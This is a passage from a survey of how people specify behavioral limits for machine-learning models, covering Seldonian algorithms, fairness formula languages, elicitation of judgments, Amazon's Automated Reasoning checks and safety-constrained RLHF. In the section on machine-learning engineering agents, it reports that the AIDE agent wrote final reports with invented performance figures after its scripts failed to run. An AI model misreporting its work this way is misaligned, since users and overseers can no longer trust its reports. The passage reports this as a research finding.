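A separate part of the toolkit trains models on data sets of different sizes and plots their accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a model, and how often the returned model breaks the constraint. Hoag and colleagues demonstrate the plots on synthetic house prices, with a constraint that predictions be about equally accurate in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model, and that model always broke the constraint. The Seldonian algorithm's models never broke it, but their predictions were less accurate, and the algorithm needed about 1,000 records before it returned any.

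These plots could help a lender decide whether to collect more data or accept a looser tolerance. However, producing them takes programming, and even installing the editor involves copying code from GitHub and starting a web server from the command line. Hoag and colleagues wrote the toolkit for software engineers, and the feedback they mention came from six groups of computer science graduate students.

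No published study appears to have tested the editor with doctors, teachers or lenders. Using it may well be easier for them than writing code, but there is no evidence about how often they would build the constraint they intended.

### What the language can and cannot state

Besides gaps like the one above, the language makes it easy to write limits on single rates, ratios and minimum levels of performance:

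- A false positive rate of at most 20% among women in group R1: (FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2

- The 80% rule: 0.8 - min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]), (PR | [F])/(PR | [M]))
- A new policy that performs at least as well as a current policy with a score of 0.5: J_pi_new >= 0.5

The last formula treats 0.5 as exact, although the current policy's score is usually an estimate too. The outcome-score interface avoids this error because g includes the current policy's average.

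A lender's data may show that a borrower repaid, but not that the borrower skipped medication to do it, so no formula based on that data can limit the harm. Other harms are obvious to anyone watching but hard to express as a formula. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. An outcome score suits this case better than a typed expression, if someone can tell from the recordings when an injury occurred.

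A formula can only refer to groups that the data identify. A lender who never recorded applicants' ethnicity cannot limit the gap between ethnic groups, even though the model does not need that column to make predictions. Combining attributes also shrinks the sample quickly. Suppose the safety data include 500 women in group R1, of whom 100 would default. The false positive rate uses only those 100 records. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 12 percentage points, so to meet a 20% limit the model can wrongly approve at most 7 of the 100.

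A rate counts records regardless of when events happened, so it cannot express a rule such as "do not recommend a second correction dose within three hours of the first." An outcome score can, because the physician scores the whole day and can give −1 to any day that breaks the rule. To use such a rule in a typed formula, someone would first have to add a column that marks the affected records.

Sivaraman, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo*, present a query language that makes this kind of column easier to create. For example, this query counts a patient's diagnoses in the 30 days before each visit:

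count {Diagnosis} from #now - 30 days to #now at every {Visit}

Similar queries in standard database languages can take dozens of lines. Tempo defines what a model predicts, for whom and when, but it doesn't enforce limits on the model's behavior. An engineer could still use it to prepare data for a constraint.

Sivaraman and colleagues expect data scientists to write the queries and domain experts to criticize the results. They illustrate this with an invented data scientist and clinician who use real hospital records to predict readmission within 90 days. The model looks accurate, but the software warns that just three variables, two of them about past admissions, predict readmission nearly as well. The patients most likely to return have more than 20 past admissions, and clinicians would already know they are at high risk. The clinician can therefore see, without reading the query, that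 the model's alerts would add little. A similar display might help users check a behavioral constraint, for instance by showing the applicants whose decisions the constraint would change.

**Fairness to one individual.** Group rates can be equal while a model treats similar people differently. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives an example with six loan applicants. Applicants D, E and F have a protected attribute, and A, B and C do not. Only B, C, E and F have an attribute that is essential for the loan. If the lender approves A, B, E and F, two of the three applicants in each group get loans, so the groups' approval rates are equal. However, the lender has refused C, who has the essential attribute, and approved A, who lacks it.

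Their formal language can directly state the missing requirement that any two applicants with the same relevant attributes receive the same decision. It can also express inequality measures such as the Gini index, and envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to their own. These definitions compare people in pairs. The toolkit's built-in rates cannot do this, although a developer could add a custom function that does.

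Users of the language build a definition by connecting blocks called tiles. To check for equality, one tile lists all the people, the next adds up what each person received, and the last checks whether the totals are equal. Tiles connect only if one tile's output is the right type of input for the next, which prevents some mistakes. Mendez and Kampik acknowledge that their notation may be hard to read and leave testing its readability to future work. Most of their examples are small and invented. Their software evaluates a completed distribution among a known list of people, so it doesn't train a model or guarantee anything about future applicants.

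To turn individual fairness into a behavioral constraint, a user would need a number, such as the share of pairs of similar people that the model treats differently. A 1% limit on this share would still allow the model to treat a particular applicant unfairly. The user would also have to define which people are similar, and *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) shows how difficult that can be. The paper's graphical tool changes only a person's recorded sex and checks whether the predicted outcome changes. It detects possible discrimination but doesn't enforce a limit.

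Yu and colleagues checked 100 of these comparisons by hand and found a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. In one false positive, the model predicted a high income for a man listed as a husband. Changing his sex to female lowered the prediction, but also changing "husband" to "wife" restored it. The researchers then asked 17 students to construct better comparisons, and 9 found one in which the prediction changed. In 12 reviews of these comparisons, the students always judged the altered person realistic. In 6 of the reviews, they thought the person differed too much from the original, so people may disagree about which applicants are similar even if they agree that similar applicants deserve the same treatment.

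### The cost of a more expressive language

A narrower language is easier for an algorithm to handle. Fairlearn, Microsoft's open-source fairness library, has a training method that accepts linear constraints, which are sums of averages multiplied by fixed numbers. A limit on the gap between two approval rates fits this form if the user writes one inequality for each direction. The 80% rule also fits once someone rewrites it without division:

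0.8 × PR(A) − PR(B) ≤ 0 and 0.8 × PR(B) − PR(A) ≤ 0

Giguere presents the 80% rule as an example of why users need a language that allows ratios. Judging by the rewritten version of the rule, the main benefit seems to be convenience, since users can type the rule as they would say it. Other limits do require more than linear constraints. For example, a lender might want the share of approved applicants who repay to differ by at most 0.05 between groups. The model determines who is approved, so both the numerator and the denominator of each share depend on it. Users can write this limit directly in Giguere's language. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's documentation, newer versions of Fairlearn support more of the fairness measures from the 2019 paper than the version Thomas and colleagues tested.

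With a richer language, two formulas that mean the same thing can produce different results. Suppose the lender limits the relative gap between groups A and B to 0.18. There are two equivalent ways to write the gap:

(PR(A) − PR(B)) / PR(A) and 1 − PR(B)/PR(A)

In the lender's test with 5,000 records per group, the intervals were 0.599 to 0.641 for A and 0.529 to 0.571 for B. The upper bound is then 0.187 for the first version and 0.175 for the second, so the same model on the same data gets NSF with the first and passes with the second. This happens because PR(A) appears twice in the first version, and the algorithm allows it to be high in one place and low in the other. A loan officer could not tell from the two formulas which one to type. Division can cause a worse problem when a rate is close to zero. If the interval for the denominator includes zero, the bound is infinite and the result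 is NSF.

Rewriting a formula to fit the language can also make it harder to read. For example, a physician might want to limit how much blood sugar varies. Giguere notes that the language cannot express variance in its usual form, because that form places one average inside another. A user who knows the algebra can type E[X*X] − E[X]*E[X] instead, but few physicians would recognize this as a measure of variation. The algorithm may also bound the variance loosely, because it treats the two averages as unrelated.

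A developer can solve both problems for a particular measure by adding a named function with its own bound. The physician would then see the word "variance" instead of the algebra, and the algorithm could need less data to return a model. But users then depend on the developer's definition, which the name may not make clear. Even Giguere's dissertation defines disparate impact with false positive rates in one passage and with positive rates in another.

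## Deriving limits from people's judgments on cases

A loan officer who cannot choose between two fairness formulas may still be sure that two particular applicants deserve the same decision. Several research groups therefore ask people to judge concrete cases and have an algorithm derive the limit from their answers. The outcome score for insulin also relies on judgments, but the physician scores every recorded day. In the methods below, people answer a limited number of questions, and the algorithm must extend their answers to cases nobody has judged.

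### Pairs of people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, show a judge the records of two people and offer four answers:

- Both must get the same treatment.
- The first must do at least as well as the second.
- The second must do at least as well as the first.
- The model may treat them differently.

"Treatment" here means the probability that the model gives a person the favorable decision. If a judge answers that Ben should do at least as well as Ana, Ana's probability of getting a loan must not exceed Ben's. "The same treatment" produces two such constraints, one in each direction. Judges don't have to explain their answers or agree with each other. They also never say that anyone should get a loan, only how two people compare, so a model that refuses everyone satisfies every possible set of answers. Accuracy has to come from the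 objective:

minimize err(D) over D and all αᵢⱼ ≥ 0, subject to

E[h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)] ≤ αᵢⱼ + γ for every pair (i, j), and

(1/m) Σ wᵢⱼαᵢⱼ ≤ η

- D is a random mix of models, and h is a model drawn from it. An applicant's probability of approval can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
- γ is the gap allowed for every pair.
- αᵢⱼ is the excess over γ for one pair.
- wᵢⱼ is the share of judges who said that person j should do at least as well as person i.
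- m is the number of pairs the judges saw, and η caps the average weighted excess.

Suppose the model approves Ana with probability 0.7 and Ben with probability 0.4, and γ is 0.1. The gap of 0.3 exceeds γ by 0.2. If half the judges wanted Ben to do at least as well as Ana, that excess counts as 0.1. Setting η to zero enforces every judge's constraints up to γ. With γ = 0, η = 0.02 and 100 pairs, the model could completely violate a unanimous judgment on two of the pairs.

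The algorithm repeatedly finds the model with the lowest total of error and penalties for violated pairs, then raises the penalties on the pairs that model violates. It outputs a mix of the models from all rounds.

### What the bound covers

Jung and colleagues prove that the average excess on the judged pairs is probably close to the average on random new pairs from the same population. This doesn't guarantee anything about a particular pair, so Ben could still be treated much worse than Ana. The average on new pairs is also based on what the same judges would have answered, and another panel might answer differently.

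The bound covers every possible mix of models at once, which makes it very loose. For a linear model with nine inputs, guaranteeing that the two averages differ by at most 0.1 with 95% probability would take more than six billion records and well over 100 million judged pairs. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that the error eventually shrinks as data accumulate. A safety test needs far fewer pairs because it checks only one model. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 fresh pairs, with no person in more than one pair, are enough to bound that model's average excess to within 0.1. A designer could therefore use the pairwise method to select a candidate and define g as the average excess minus η.

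### Students judging criminal defendants

The researchers tried the method on the COMPAS data, which the news organization ProPublica gathered on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of the 5,829 defendants with usable records, 46% were arrested again within two years. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants, without being told who was rearrested, and decided whether a model predicting rearrest should treat the two equally. The students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of their judgments, about two-thirds.

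The algorithm then trained models for each student, with η = 0 and different values of γ. Without constraints, the error rate was 32%, and the strictest constraints pushed it to 50%, which is no better than guessing. For some students, the gap could be made much smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, while for others the algorithm could do no better than mix the most accurate model with random predictions. Students who chose more pairs tended to get less accurate models (a correlation of about 0.69 at γ = 0.3), but even among those who chose about 16 pairs, error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points.

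When the researchers pooled all the constraints and allowed some violations, the error rate returned to 32%, with an average violation of about 25%. They conclude that about a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty, although smaller violations spread over more pairs could produce the same average.

All of these results come from the training records, so the study did not test whether the models would respect the students' judgments on new defendants. The students were also not among the people such predictions affect, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from the students' answers.

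### Choosing between two models

Judgments on pairs do not reveal how much accuracy a person would give up for fairness. Metric elicitation tries to find this out by asking people to choose between models. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a person prefers whichever model has the lower cost. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, the cost is

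(1 − λ)(a₁·FPR + a₂·FNR) + λ(b₁·|FPR gap| + b₂·|FNR gap|)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The a weights reflect how bad each kind of error is, the b weights reflect how bad each gap between the groups is, and λ balances the two parts. This λ plays the same role as the penalty weight that the manager in the hiring example had no way to choose. The procedure infers the weights in three stages:

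1. The person compares models that have the same error rates in both groups. The gaps are zero, so the answers depend only on the a weights.
2. One group gets a trivial model that approves everyone or refuses everyone, while the other group's error rates vary. It is then clear which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values drop out and the answers reveal the b weights.
3. One group gets random decisions while the other's error rates vary, and the answers reveal λ.

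Each stage is a binary search in which four comparisons halve the range of possible values. At the experiments' precision of 0.001, the researchers' formulas give about 550 comparisons for two groups and 3,600 for five. Two groups would still need about 260 at a precision of 0.05. Some of the choices are also strange. In the third stage, a loan officer would reject both of the models being compared, because each makes errors at least half the time in one group.

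The method assumes that the person's preferences fit the cost formula, that the groups are known and do not overlap, and that the person answers wrongly only when two models have nearly equal costs. The experiments used simulated respondents whose preferences fit the formula by design. The results confirm that the procedure can recover the formula's weights from such respondents, but the experiments did not test whether real people's preferences fit the formula.

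Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran what they describe as the first test with real people. Ten subjects chose between models for diagnosing cancer, and the software used their choices to infer a single weight for how much worse one error was than the other. It did not compare groups. The inferred weights made missing a cancer between about 2 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. Each subject then made 15 more choices, and the inferred weight predicted 73% to 100% of them. The study had no baseline, so a fixed weight for everyone might have predicted their choices as well. All the subjects knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, which is a good reason to ask for comparisons instead of numbers.

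Even a perfectly inferred cost function is an objective rather than a limit. A model with a large gap between groups can still minimize it by being accurate enough, so a lender who wants to rule out gaps above 0.05 has to set that limit explicitly.

### Lay users and loan decisions

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, asked people for a simpler judgment, whether a single loan decision was fair. In the first study, 58 lay users had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and change the weight the model gave each attribute. They did not see how their feedback affected the model. In the second study, 66 participants worked with 100 applications, and the software retrained the model after each response and showed them the new fairness measures.

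The researchers also trained a model on everyone's feedback combined. The table gives the results for the only method they used in both studies, which adds each application marked "unfair" to the training data with its outcome reversed. Consistency measures how closely a decision matches the decisions for similar applicants, and 1 is the best score for both consistency and the disparate-impact ratio.

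| | Study 1, before | Study 1, after | Study 2, before | Study 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Disparate-impact ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Disparate-impact ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Disparate-impact ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In the first study, group fairness improved slightly on this measure and accuracy fell slightly. Individual fairness mostly got worse. One measure of it, consistency, rose by about 1% at best, and another, the Theil index of inequality, worsened under all three methods of using the feedback. In the second study, the ratios for gender and age fell even though participants could watch them change. When the model also used participants' attribute weights, the gender ratio fell to 0.78, below the 80% rule's threshold, and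 the age ratio to 0.53.

These declines don't prove the feedback failed, because participants may have wanted something else. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 said people should get the same treatment whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose a definition based on groups, and 9 chose similar treatment for similar people. In the first study, more participants changed the weight on car ownership than on gender. Combining the feedback also seems to have affected the results. Models trained on one person's feedback reduced the average gap in error rates between age groups by 5–7%, while the combined models increased it by 13–24%. Many participants had judged the same applications, possibly with conflicting answers.

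Retraining a model on people's judgments does not enforce them, although Taka and colleagues consider the approach promising. A judgment of "unfair" is one more training example, and the retrained model may still make the same decision.

### Inconsistent answers

These methods all assume that a person who sees the same case next week will give the same answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants almost never changed their answers on easy pairs, but on controversial ones about 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

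*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time on average. Models trained to predict the choices of the least stable participants had error rates 5–16% higher than models for stable participants, and they became less accurate over time. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning and consider fewer facts about each patient, while others varied without a clear pattern. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether someone has reconsidered or is just tired.

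Neither study asked about limits on a model, but unstable answers would affect both kinds of elicitation. In the pairwise method, a careless answer becomes a constraint that can reduce the model's accuracy. In metric elicitation, one wrong answer can make the binary search discard the range that contains the true weight. A judge who answered 5% of 550 comparisons wrongly would make about 27 errors. Designers could repeat some questions and drop any constraint whose answer the judge reverses, but this would lengthen an already long questionnaire.

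### Who the judges are

Jung and colleagues anticipate the objection that biased judges will produce a biased model. They reply that fairness is subjective, and that anyone who wants a neutral standard should address bias when choosing the judges. This position is consistent, but it gives a lot of power to whoever picks the panel. Hiranandani and colleagues also leave open who should answer the questions.

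Even a randomly chosen panel is only a sample of the population. If 60% of 43 judges want equal treatment for a pair, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 41% for the share of the population that wants it. Showing the same judges more pairs doesn't narrow that margin.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) collected 12,000 judgments from 30 Black and 30 white respondents on how far apart the risk scores of two similar defendants could acceptably be. The median acceptable gap was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, but the study could not establish that the two populations differ. Agreement within each group was moderate (about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A limit set at the median would therefore be too loose for many people in either group, and choosing one limit for everyone would take negotiation or a vote.

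### Adding a guarantee

A Seldonian algorithm takes the constraint function g as given, and its δ covers the chance that the data misrepresent future cases. When g is estimated from people's judgments, as in the language-model work of Chittepu and colleagues, δ does not cover errors in that estimate.

Shah quantifies the uncertainty about how large a gap between two people's scores respondents will accept. Respondents see pairs of scores and say whether each gap is acceptable. The method assumes that the probability of acceptance falls as the gap grows, following a logistic curve of known steepness, and it computes a confidence interval for the tolerance. It then changes the scores as little as possible to satisfy the smallest tolerance in the interval. For example, if two people have scores of 0 and 0.4 and the tolerance is 0.1, the new scores are 0.15 and 0.25. With probability at least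 1 − δ, the new scores meet the respondents' true tolerance.

This guarantee applies only to a fixed list of people, and extending it to new applicants requires further assumptions. A designer could in principle use half of δ for the tolerance and half for a safety test on new cases. The total failure probability would then stay below δ if the assumptions about the respondents hold.

The same paper shows that a limit on scores can be met without changing any decisions. Shrinking every score toward 0.5 by a factor of ten eliminated all observed violations and left accuracy at 68.1%, since everyone stayed on the same side of 0.5. But the scores became much less informative, and two similar defendants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 would still get opposite decisions.

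Other methods guarantee something weaker or narrower. In Bechavod (2024), *Monotone Individual Fairness*, human auditors report unfair pairs as the system makes decisions, and the number of violations grows no faster than T^(5/6) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, that allows 100,000 violations in a million rounds, so the rate falls over time but no limit applies from the start. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people only have to stop a robot's run when it becomes unsafe. The method uses these judgments to build a warning system guaranteed to flag a chosen share of the robot's future errors. People don't have to define "unsafe", but the guarantee covers only the warnings, not how often the robot makes errors.

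## Writing limits in ordinary language

Users of the interfaces described so far supply a formula, a score or a series of judgments. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues left open whether users with little experience of computers could instead define undesirable behavior in natural language. Anyone can now type "be fair to patients with dark skin" into a language model and get working code back, but whether the code enforces that request depends on how the sentence is processed.

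In the simplest design, the sentence stating the limit is part of a prompt, and a language model may or may not follow it. In a more careful design, a language model translates the sentence into a formal rule, which a separate program then enforces. A third design replaces the sentence with examples. People label which of two outputs is more harmful, a model learns to score harm from those labels, and an algorithm limits the score.

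### A sentence in the prompt

A machine-learning engineering agent is a program that uses a language model to write, run and improve training code. The user supplies data and a description of the task, and the agent returns a finished script. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested two of these agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, on a request from an imagined dermatologist. The agents had more than 17,000 skin images with skin-tone labels and had to produce a model that separates malignant lesions from benign ones. The researchers wrote the request at four levels of detail, each adding to the one before:

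1. A plain request for a model that classifies lesions.
2. The instruction "Be fair towards skin tone."
3. A target: the gap in AUC between light and dark skin should be minimal, without compromising overall performance.
4. Suggested methods, such as filtering the images or giving some groups more weight in training.

AUC is the probability that a model scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each agent ran seven times on each version of the request, for 56 runs. The researchers then tested the resulting models on 656 images from a different collection, balanced between light and dark skin. They also read each script to see what it did about fairness.

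| Request | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No script used the skin-tone labels | About half used skin tone as an input, and none tried to improve fairness |
| "Be fair" | No script used the skin-tone labels | Scripts used skin tone as an input and reweighted malignant and benign images, regardless of skin tone |
| Target | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | Much the same, but 2 of 7 reported AUC for each group |
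| Methods | 7 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | 2 of 7 reweighted the skin-tone groups |

Seven runs give only a rough estimate of how often an agent acts on a request, since 3 out of 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Still, AIDE did not act on the sentence a dermatologist would be most likely to write, and it acted every time only when the request named techniques that few dermatologists know.

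Even the scripts that acted did not produce fairer models. Most of AIDE's relied on reweighting, which makes errors on images from a rare group count for more during training. When Richter and colleagues inspected the intermediate results, the AUC for the darkest skin was often close to 0.5. They infer that reweighting cannot help when a model can barely tell malignant from benign in that group. This is probably because counting the same few images more heavily adds no information about what melanoma looks like on dark skin. Every generated model scored at least 10 points lower in AUC than a panel of three dermatologists. A pipeline written by human experts had a far smaller gap between skin tones. The experts had removed duplicate and noisy images, and they considered the gap as well as overall AUC when choosing which version of the model to keep.

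A dermatologist could not have relied on the agent's account of its work. Because of a bug in AIDE, many scripts never ran, and some sessions ended without a working pipeline. The agent still wrote final reports with invented performance figures, and the researchers had to patch the software before continuing.

Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and AIDE also used o4-mini. These models date from spring 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably act on the short request more often and write better code. The counts in the table are therefore weak evidence of what agents can do now.

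None of the four versions of the request contains a limit, so a better model would not fix the request. "Minimal" doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable, and no version gives a failure probability, so there is no criterion for a script to pass or fail. A user who knew to ask for a safety test with both numbers might well get one. The guarantee would then come from the test, and someone would have to confirm that the code ran it correctly on images not used in training.

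### From a written policy to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a service that translates written policies into logic, called Automated Reasoning checks. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues reported newer measurements in a later version of the paper. The service handles every step of turning a sentence into a rule that a program can apply. It is not a Seldonian algorithm, because it checks a chatbot's answers one at a time and doesn't train anything.

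AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses the example of a company where full-time employees become eligible for parental leave after more than 12 months. The steps are:

1. A language model reads the company's handbook and defines variables: isFullTime (true or false), tenureMonths (a whole number) and eligibleForParentalLeave (true or false). Each gets a description in plain English.
2. The model writes the rule in a standard logic language, where "=>" means "if … then" and each operator comes before the things it applies to:

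   (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

3. An employee tells the chatbot that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot says yes. Language models translate this exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true.
4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values of the variables can satisfy a set of formulas, looks for a case where the rule and the premises hold but the claim is false. No such case exists, so the answer is valid.

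The fourth step is mathematically sound, so its verdict is correct if the formulas capture what the handbook and the employee meant. The first three steps use language models and can go wrong.

The service has several other verdicts, shown here for the same rule.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules | Full-time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Full-time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |
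| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Part-time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | An employee who is both full-time and part-time |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |

The translation in the third row looks faithful but loses part of the meaning. Most people would take the handbook to exclude part-time employees, but the formula covers only the case where someone is full-time. A chatbot that wrongly promised leave to a part-time employee would therefore get "satisfiable" instead of "invalid". To rule that answer out, the company needs a second rule that nobody else is eligible.

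The verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid, although it will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the phrases it could not translate. The service never blocks an answer, so the company has to program its own software to handle each verdict.

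### How people and programs find translation errors

To catch errors in step 3, three language models translate the same exchange independently, and the solver checks whether their formulas are logically equivalent. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the service returns two competing translations and a case in which they give different results. In an AWS example, one model translates "5%" as interestRate = 5 and another as interestRate = 0.05. Stating the unit in the variable's description resolves the ambiguity. Similarly, the description of tenureMonths should explain that two years means 24 months.

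The service reports the share of translations that agree as a "confidence" score. This score is not the probability that the translation is right, because all three models can misread a sentence in the same way. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, used independent translations by two models, several audits and expert review, but still warns that shared misreadings may remain in its published answers.

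The three-way comparison applies only to the chatbot's exchanges, so errors in the rules themselves need other checks. The service links each rule to the sentences that support it and can display the rules in structured English. It can also generate scenarios from the rules for a person to judge. AWS advises customers to review these scenarios before writing test questions with known answers, so that they can tell a wrong rule from a wrong translation of the question. The next section discusses how well people without training can judge a formal rule.

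An and colleagues applied this process to Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but it later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model had turned the earlier statement into a rule without exceptions, so a question about denied boarding contradicted the rules and got the verdict "impossible". That error was easy to trace because the service identified the two conflicting rules. Other problems were in the policy itself, which offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who traveled anyway can claim it. Even an accurate translator can't resolve that ambiguity, because only the airline can decide what it meant.

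A newer feature automates part of the repair. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), customers can write tests in ordinary language and have the system work out what changes would make the policy pass. This saves effort, but rules adjusted to pass one set of tests may fail others, just as a model can do well on its training data and poorly on new data. Customers should therefore keep some tests out of the refinement and use them to check the result.

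### How often the translation is right

An and colleagues tested the whole service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents, using rules that no person had corrected. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

| | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
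| One translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Three language models as judges, no logic | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |

The researchers report 99.4% "soundness" for the first row, which means that 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. As with the Seldonian guarantee, refusing to approve always counts as a success, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. The last column matters more to someone who has just received an approval, and there the logic-based service is only slightly better than language models that judge the answers directly. It also approves less than half as many correct answers as they do. An and colleagues accept this tradeoff because a wrong approval can do real harm in a regulated industry, whereas a refusal only sends the question to a person or back to the chatbot for another attempt.

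Human correction helped in the Ryanair study. The service approved 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 correct ones before the corrections, and none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones afterwards. The researchers spent several hours on the corrections and used about two-thirds of the test questions while making them. Even if all 18 wrong answers had been new, a service that approves up to 15% of wrong answers could plausibly have caught every one.

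Sending a rejected answer back to the chatbot for revision raises the approval rate further. On policies from six businesses, the rate rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. However, the service itself graded the answers, and each round gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. The results are more reassuring for 14 questions that the documents did not answer. After up to ten revisions, the service had approved an answer to only one of them, while the panel of language-model judges had approved answers to nine.

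Other researchers have measured the translation step alone, mostly with small models. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) used a solver to check whether each translation of an English statement was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Five small open models got between 4% and 43% right on the first attempt. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 44% after training on a larger model's translations. With ten attempts per statement, it produced at least one correct translation 55% of the time.

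Correct grammar is much easier to achieve than correct meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model translated requirements into temporal logic, which can express the order of events. A few examples and software that enforced the grammar raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in earlier work on a planning language, where over 96% of translations were well-formed but only 25–34% were correct on one benchmark. Software automatically rejects malformed formulas, but it will run a well-formed formula that has the wrong meaning without warning the user.

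The strongest models of late 2026 would very likely do better on all these tests. But a better translator cannot remove every error, because a sentence does not always have a single correct translation. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), two careful annotators did not always assign a sentence to the same type of rule (their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

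*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses linguistic analysis to work out the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence. It certifies a translation that is equivalent to at least one of them, and it can also abstain. The guarantee assumes that every reading the analysis produces is legitimate, and it doesn't identify which one the user meant. For example, "All applicants without a guarantor are not approved" can mean that none of them get loans or that some don't, and the method could certify either.

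Translation can still be useful when people check the results. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a state-owned tourism company that used a language model to turn its written pricing policies into decision trees. Ordinary software then applied the trees to 3,960 orders over six months, and staff corrected mismatches that the system flagged. This approach suits pricing because staff can compare each price with the written policy.

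Many limits contain words that no variable captures, such as "discourage" in a teacher's rule that a tutoring program must not discourage students. *SCOPE* (2026) breaks such policies into small questions for cheap language models and combines the answers with exact code. It also searches for cases where a question no longer matches the clause it came from. Because the answers are a model's judgments, soundness becomes a matter of probability, as *Position* (2026) argues about learned verifiers. A designer who accepts this can try to measure that probability.

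### A learned harm score with a statistical limit

Chittepu and colleagues take that approach in their work on small language models. They adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses, one model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model then trains to produce responses that score well. The comparisons came from an existing data set in which people had judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. The cost model gives each response a number C, chosen so that

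Pr(people judge response 1 more harmful than response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂))

If two responses have costs of 2 and 0, the cost model predicts that people will call the first one more harmful 88% of the time.

The user sets a threshold τ for the language model's average cost. Candidate selection maximizes reward while requiring that

average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ τ

K adds two margins from the t-test. One allows for the small batch of responses available at each training step, and the other for the size of the safety data. The researchers multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2 to correct for repeated selection, much as Thomas and colleagues double their interval. In the safety test, the finished model answers 4,000 prompts held back from training, and the algorithm applies the t-test to the cost model's scores for those answers.

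In the main experiment, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, the researchers ran the algorithm 30 times on resampled data, and none of the returned models broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a violation would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test stopping an unacceptable model.

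A second experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost during training but has no safety test. The researchers trained one model with each method at each of five thresholds. Both methods produced models that met the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method did so at −9 and −12. One run per threshold is too few to estimate failure rates well, but the results show that training under a limit doesn't ensure that the finished model meets it.

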